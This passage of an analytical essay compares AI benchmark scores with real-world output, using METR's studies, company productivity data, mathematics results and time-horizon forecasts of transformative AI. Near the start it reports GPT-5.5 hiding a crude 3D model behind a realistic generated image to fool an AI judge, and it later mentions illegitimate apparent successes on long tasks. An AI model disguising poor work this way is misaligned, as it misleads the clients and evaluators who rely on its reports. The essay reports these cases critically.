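| Earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

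In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid this with a realistic picture from an image generator. A judge would notice only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which the AI judge could not do reliably. The AI judge still ranked the AI models roughly correctly. A forecaster who relied on it would have known which AI model was best but thought that AI could do two or three times as many projects as it could.

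### Code that passes its tests

Benchmark scores can be checked more directly in software, because the people who decide whether to accept real code can also judge the code that models write for a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works.

The research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI patches as they would any contribution. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the same projects had once approved. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, but the adjusted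 rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average.

Some patches were only untidy, but others broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The acceptance rate also seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. That would worry forecasters, but the evidence is weak. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

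Automated tests can also score AI too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in one problem out of 27.

The models in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the failures. The study is therefore good evidence of what a benchmark score meant in 2025, but it cannot show how much code from late-2026 models maintainers would accept.

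### Are developers faster?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Few people had expected a slowdown, because the best models could already solve around half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, on their own.

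METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and the true gain was probably larger.

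Workers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, workers reported a median threefold increase in speed and said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

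Company records avoid the problems of both refusals and self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double their productivity within a year. The official metric was accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer per month.

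Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. Someone who predicted from coding benchmarks in 2024 that AI would soon write most of a company's code would have been right about this company.

The effect of AI on each developer is harder to establish, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% to 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level. The company had also chosen well-funded tools and encouraged their use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

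Goodhart's law predicts that a public target will invite gaming. Developers could have doubled their count of changes by splitting each one in two, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. This is good evidence that the developers did more work, though He and colleagues point out that it does not show how much the extra code was worth.

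Code review became the new difficulty. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company reversed no more changes than before, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted.

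### From more code to more output

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared coding activity, such as pull requests, with the working software customers pay for. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

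Company accounts show even less change. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve measures that might reveal an economic transformation, and seven showed no evidence of one in May 2026.

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures don't measure AI's usefulness, because construction counts towards GDP even if the finished computers sit idle. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large".

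### The proofs of 2026

AI has reached some of the most famous milestones in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer can check line by line was ready the next day. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, was also found with AI.

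The closest benchmark is probably Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of advanced problems with answers that a computer can check. The table lists its scores beside the results. The July score, based on a revised set of problems, is from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and the September score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | New mathematical result |
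|---|---|---|
| April | 39.6% (GPT-5.5 Pro) | |
| May | | OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 |
| July | 82.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | |
| September | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | |
| October | | Local smoothing conjecture |
| November | | Riemann hypothesis |

The benchmark did point towards these results. Its score doubled between April and July, which gave forecasters good reason to expect that AI would soon solve important open problems.

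The benchmark was much less useful for predicting dates. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 1.6 percentage points more than the version before it, so the trend in April gave little indication of what followed. In May, OpenAI used an internal model to resolve the unit distance conjecture, while public models still failed more than half of the Tier 4 problems. Forecasters outside the company had no score for the internal model. After September, scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis from one that couldn't. Nobody could have named the required score in advance anyway, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone has solved it.

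AI's record in mathematics may look better than it is, because people hear about the problems it solves and rarely about those on which it fails. The proofs therefore don't show how often AI succeeds, but even one is enough to show that it can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades.

High scores led to results sooner in mathematics than in business, partly because a correct proof is the finished product. A mathematician may still want to understand and simplify it, but it counts without a client accepting it or a company reorganising. Mathematics resembles chess and solar power in this respect, since the metric was also close to the milestone in those fields.

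Mathematics also forgives failure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one proof in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%.

On average, about five of the 500 attempts would succeed. If a computer can check every attempt, the 495 or so bad ones use up only computing time. But a freelance client who received 500 floor plans, five of them correct, would have to find one of the five. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do at its best, but weaker evidence of how reliably it does ordinary work.

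### Why output lags behind scores

One explanation for the gap is that tests omit parts of the job. The evidence is strong for single tasks, where maintainers rejected half of the code that had passed its tests. Researchers could measure the effect by putting the missing parts back, such as by giving a model a GDPval task with vague instructions and a client who answers questions. If the score fell sharply, omission would explain much of the gap. But omission cannot explain why releases rose so much less than coding activity, because that code was already part of real projects.

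For that, a bottleneck elsewhere in the process is a better explanation. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from extra processor cores, applies to people as well. Let c be the share of the work behind a release that consists of writing code. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases increase by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8).

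This equals 1.3 when c is about 36%, a believable share. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. Releases could then rise by only 56% even if writing code took no time. The calculation uses the highest estimate of the increase in coding activity, so it shows only that a bottleneck could explain the gap without any fault in the benchmarks.

Code review is the obvious place to look for a bottleneck, but the company that He and colleagues studied still accepted 85% of pull requests, so the extra code did not get stuck there. Reviewers coped by commenting on less of the code and leaving more of the reviewing to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but its results do not support the idea that this removes the extra load.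 A company could test whether review is holding back releases by adding reviewers, changing nothing else, and seeing whether releases rise.

Slow adaptation by companies probably matters too. Computers raised productivity between the 1970s and the 1990s only where companies also reorganised work and taught new skills. In He and colleagues' data, developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and most of the further gain came with heavier use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

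The best way to test for slow adaptation is to track a company's output between model releases. If output keeps rising while the model stays the same, people are still learning to use it, whereas a jump with each new model means the AI was the limit. One study looked for such jumps and found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of three releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a reliable comparison.

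Economic statistics may also be too coarse to show gains that already exist. Suppose software developers earn 2% of all wages and each now produces 46% more. Total output would rise by about 0.9%, which over two years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. If this explanation is right, industries that use AI heavily should grow faster than others before the effect is visible in national figures. The share of companies reporting an effect on profits to McKinsey stayed at 37%, which is some evidence against the explanation because managers don't need official statistics to see their own profits. But the share could stay flat while gains grew, since a company that already reported a small effect would still be counted the same way if the effect became larger.

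In software, the evidence favours a combination of two explanations, that the tests leave out parts of the work and that other steps in the process limit the gains. For the economy as a whole, nobody can yet tell whether adaptation is slow or the gains are too small to see. The most informative experiment would randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI for long enough to release a product, and then count what customers used. METR's second trial suggests this would be difficult, because METR could not persuade enough developers to give up AI for half of their tasks, even when it paid them $50 an hour to work on projects they chose.

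## From a benchmark trend to a forecast of transformative AI

Most people who forecast transformative AI from a trend rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer describes it as many people's "first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. It is a good metric for trying all the checks together because an hour of work is easier to interpret than a percentage of test questions, and the record goes back to 2019.

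### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. In symbols,

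success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is a half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, gives its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes. Those figures make b about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it.

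A two-hour horizon means that an AI has an even chance of success, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth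 from very different starting levels.

Agents do worse on messier tasks than task length would predict. METR rated its original tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, such as whether a task involved a novel situation or real-time coordination. Performance on the messier half improved about as fast as on the cleaner half, which gives some support to extrapolating the trend. But the average task had only 3.2 of the sixteen features and none had more than eight, while METR thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how fast agents are improving at work as messy as research.

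### The latest horizon and doubling time

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks. METR had enlarged its task set only that January, but by March Cotra described it as nearly saturated.

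The data on long tasks are also weaker. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. When METR added a newer model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 is therefore a safer starting point for calculations than its successors.

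METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025. With the enlarged task set, the long-run estimate is 196 days. For models since 2023, Metavert reports METR's estimate as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found that dropping the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than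 they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

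### How earlier extrapolations turned out

In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Extending METR's trend, with its seven-month doubling time, for a year would have given a forecast of 2.7 hours for February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than four times that forecast, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was above it. A four-month doubling time, which METR had mentioned as a possibility, would have given 6.7 hours.

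Bolder forecasts did worse in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two hours that month. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% that month, but it was about 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%.

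Forecasters then made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

The simple extrapolation was too slow, the most dramatic forecasts were too fast, and all of them were wrong by months rather than decades. This resembles the record for technology costs, but it covers less than two years and includes only predictions of the metric. The closest thing to a test on a milestone is OpenAI's goal, announced in autumn 2025, of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI declared that goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026) and now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set the target, built the system and judged the result,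 so this deserves less weight than an outside forecast that came true.

### The forecast in four parts

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world. A forecast that reaches this by way of the time horizon looks like this:

- Metric: METR's 50% time horizon.
- Milestone: AI that can carry out AI research without people, as the last step before transformative AI.
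- Link: research consists of projects, so an AI that can complete a year-long project can do what researchers do, including building better AI.
- Date: the day the horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours.

The time needed is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

With a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 129 × log₂(2,000/12), or 952 days, in September 2028. The table changes one assumption at a time.

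| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | September 2028 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was 66 hours | 4.9 | November 2027 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours | 8.6 | February 2029 |
| The horizon doubles every 196 days | 7.4 | January 2030 |
| The target is one month of work | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| The target is three years of work | 9.0 | April 2029 |
| The success rate must be 80%, with GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 between the two horizons | 9.8 | July 2029 |
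| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7.4 | January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 7.4 | September 2029 |

Every date falls within about two and a half years. The logarithm makes the forecast forgiving, as it did for self-driving cars.

The target horizon is the least certain input. The AI Futures Project has used the horizon to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to this milestone. They now prefer to extrapolate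 how much AI speeds up programmers.

They also describe strong disagreement about whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete should come faster than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require less new skill. If the first doubling took 129 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together would take 129/0.1 = 1,290 days, and AI would be able to complete tasks of any length in the summer of 2029. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumed 10%, which nobody can yet measure.

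### If real work is harder than the tests

If real work is so much messier than METR's tasks that an AI needs a time horizon ten times as long to do it, the horizon must double another 3.3 times. At one doubling every four months, that adds about 13 months to the forecast. A hundredfold gap adds about 27 months. People who extrapolate the trend can therefore agree with critics that the gap between the tasks and real work is large and still expect the milestone within a few years.

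Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI agents. Naam compares the 80% horizons in that data with those implied by the same models' benchmark results. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the formula, gaps of that size would delay the forecast by 20 or 21 months. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with the 26.7 hours that benchmarks imply for the best models available on 1 September 2026. The benchmark figure is 133 times as long, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

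The larger ratio may be exaggerated. Naam did not have METR measurements for the newest models and estimated them from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Extending METR's trend from Opus 4.6 to the same date, using GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 hours instead of 26.7. Either the newest models beat the trend or the conversion overstates their horizons.

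Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% are impossible at any length, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, the 94% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of the gap. The gap does look smaller at 50% success. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, which puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours.

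Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. The arithmetic above works only if the horizon on real work doubles as fast as the horizon on tests. Going from a 12-minute horizon in September 2026 to a one-year horizon takes 13.3 doublings, which would last until early 2031 at four months each, or until the end of 2039 at one year each.

The evidence for a growing gap covers only June to October 2026, enough time for one doubling if the doubling time is four months. Researchers also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could hide real progress. Waymo's test miles may have become harder in the same way once its cars could handle the easy streets alone. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. Naam's data are good evidence of a large gap, but another year or two of data will show whether the two horizons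 grow at different speeds.

Transformative AI may also require an ability that no number of doublings in the benchmark trend would supply. The best candidate is judgement about what is worth doing. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from a result of zero, and models may or may not improve quickly at such work once they begin to succeed at it.

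Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is a November follow-up to the September report. In the figures Udinmwen takes from it, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. An average horizon hides such differences, and a research project can stall on whichever step the AI does worst.

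### Limits on the drivers

Engineers could split the rise in clock speed into the contributions of faster gates and shorter pipeline stages, and work out when shortening the stages would stop helping. The main drivers of AI progress are training compute, the money that pays for it, data and better algorithms.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats an AI's capability as its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which implies that they now supply roughly half to two-thirds of it. If the horizon grows in step with overall progress, and training compute stopped growing while algorithms kept their pace, the horizon's doubling time would rise from about four months to between six and nine. The 2028 date would then move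 to 2030 or 2031. The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Spending on training runs cannot keep growing at its past rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost $1 trillion in about 2035, or roughly 3% of American GDP. Growth has to slow before then, but the limit lies some years after the dates in the table. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which they count as a reason to forecast later dates.

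The history of clock speed suggests looking for costs that rise with the metric. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of coding-agent compute in a day. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost nearly $6 million. Companies will pay this only while they think the work is worth more than it costs, and compute used to run agents can't also be used for experiments or training.

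Data was once the driver closest to its limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method generates its own training data, but it works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check nearly all of METR's original tasks, so reinforcement learning probably raises the time horizon faster than it raises ability at work that a computer can't check.

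Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. By ryan_greenblatt's estimate, the horizon doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, as developers moved more of their training compute into reinforcement learning. That share cannot exceed 100%, just as designers could not shorten pipeline stages indefinitely. If this gain ran out and the doubling time returned to 196 days, the milestone would move from September 2028 to about January 2030. METR's November update does not seem to show such a slowdown.

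Chip designers could calculate the shortest useful pipeline stage, but no one can calculate a comparable limit for learning algorithms. New ideas seem to get harder to find, so keeping up the pace of progress takes more and more research, which AI itself might supply.

### AI that does AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers.

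Cotra works out what a doubling would require. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, then

research speed = √(labour × compute).

To double the overall pace of progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. With compute fixed, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with that estimate, but such self-reports can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

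METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct test. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows that a better model helps researchers more, at least on one task with a measurable result.

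Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, and coding tests don't measure this skill. Good choices matter because a shortage of compute is the factor most likely to slow automated research. In Cotra's formula, learning twice as much from each experiment would have the same effect as doubling the compute, making research √2 (about 1.4) times as fast.

AI research also requires noticing which questions are worth asking, dropping unpromising projects, and judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in the largest training run. The useless evaluations in METR's November test suggest that models are still weak at noticing worthwhile questions. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

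AI progress can slow even as better AI speeds up research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Suppose that doubling AI's capability triples the labour. With compute fixed, research then runs √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. If the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, it takes 2/√3, or about 1.15, times as long, and progress slows. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it takes about 0.87 times as long, and progress accelerates. Nobody knows these numbers precisely enough to say which case applies.

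Davidson thinks METR's report rules out the strongest claims that compute would hold research back, since progress has already doubled. He thinks a shortage could still matter later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every forecaster in the group expects an AI researcher better than the best human team to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

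By the forecasters' own measures, benchmark progress had been slower than in *AI 2027*, while the speed-up in research was five months ahead of it. If the two disagree, the research speed-up deserves more weight because it is closer to the milestone. But the estimate of that speed-up comes from one company, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. It justifies raising the probability of early dates, but probably not ruling out late ones.

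### Trend readers and their critics

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, made the best-known case for trusting the trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared sceptics to people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because cases were still few. He argued that sceptics see an AI make a foolish mistake and conclude that it will not do the job for a long time, although it could not attempt the job a year earlier. He predicted that models would be able to work for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's tests in February. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and the sceptics have not offered another metric with a better record.

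The successful predictions support the claim that the horizon will keep growing, but they don't test whether a longer horizon leads to AI that replaces researchers. The comparison with Covid-19 is also imperfect. Epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others, whereas the horizon has doubled because companies kept adding compute and finding better methods, which they could stop doing. The comparison will become much better if AI research starts to sustain itself.

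A second group of critics objects to the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need units of equal size, such as degrees Celsius, and that AI capability has none. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, but multiplying it by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

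However, a forecast of when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours requires only that the relationship between the date and the horizon continue, not that the steps be equal in difficulty. Forecasters can check that relationship against later models. Fithian's result is a reason to distrust the part of the trend that crosses the easy stretch. Lewis's objection is more serious for the claim that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, because the published measurement comes from an internal version of the Epoch index. If a point on that index is easier to gain at the top than lower down, progress could look twice as fast even if it isn't. METR says it had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted it.

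Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if it becomes very capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and companies changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals and banks will also want proof of reliability before they let AI act alone. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profits has stayed flat, which fits this account, as do METR's latest results. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

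Their argument is strongest for the economic version of transformative AI, which requires a change in output. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulators or reluctant customers. It also does not affect the part of Karnofsky's definition that requires only that AI could do most jobs at about the cost of human labour. A forecaster might reasonably expect automated AI research around 2028 and a transformed economy many years later. The two dates would be close together only if better AI also made it much easier for companies to adopt AI.

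### Where the historical cases fit AI

Fusion forecasters had one main metric, while AI forecasters have dozens. Having more metrics should make forecasters less likely to be misled by any one of them, but AI benchmarks are not independent. The same few companies train the same models on similar kinds of tasks, so twenty rising scores may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

AI tests also stop measuring progress once models master them. METR has had to replace its tasks for this reason, and its long-run trend joins several task sets together. METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. Clock speed never had this problem, and physicists could compare the triple product of a 1969 tokamak with that of one from 1995. Changing the tasks makes a ten-year AI forecast much less secure than a two-year one.

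A benchmark trend is stronger evidence of general progress in language models than it was in chess computers. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a language model that gets better at coding usually gets better at many other tasks too. The evidence is still imperfect, as the gap between models' coding ability and their judgement shows.

AI is also useful before it reaches the milestone, so companies can sell each partial success. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. A fusion plant that works half as well as it should is worth nothing, and governments lost patience with paying for one. Revenue makes a sudden loss of funding less likely for AI than it was for fusion, and millions of users give direct evidence of quality, which fusion researchers never had. Self-driving cars are the closest parallel,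 since a limited service arrived years before a car that can drive anywhere.

### What should move the forecast

These observations should move the date earlier:

- The 80% horizon on OpenAI's or Google's own work grows as fast as METR's. From 12 minutes in September 2026, a four-month doubling time would give about an hour by June 2027.
- METR's staff start to find some of the evaluations that models design useful.
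- A model meets Epoch's standard for an employee.
- Research keeps speeding up at a company whose compute is growing no faster than before, and outsiders can see the evidence.

These should move it later:

- The doubling time on an unchanged set of tasks rises to 196 days or more for a year.
- The horizon on real work keeps growing more slowly than the horizon on tests through 2027.
- Companies cut their training budgets, or governments limit how fast they may train new models.
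- Models get better at running experiments, but people still have to choose nearly all the questions.

A record score on a nearly saturated test should change a forecast of transformative AI very little, and so should a single model's time horizon when its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.
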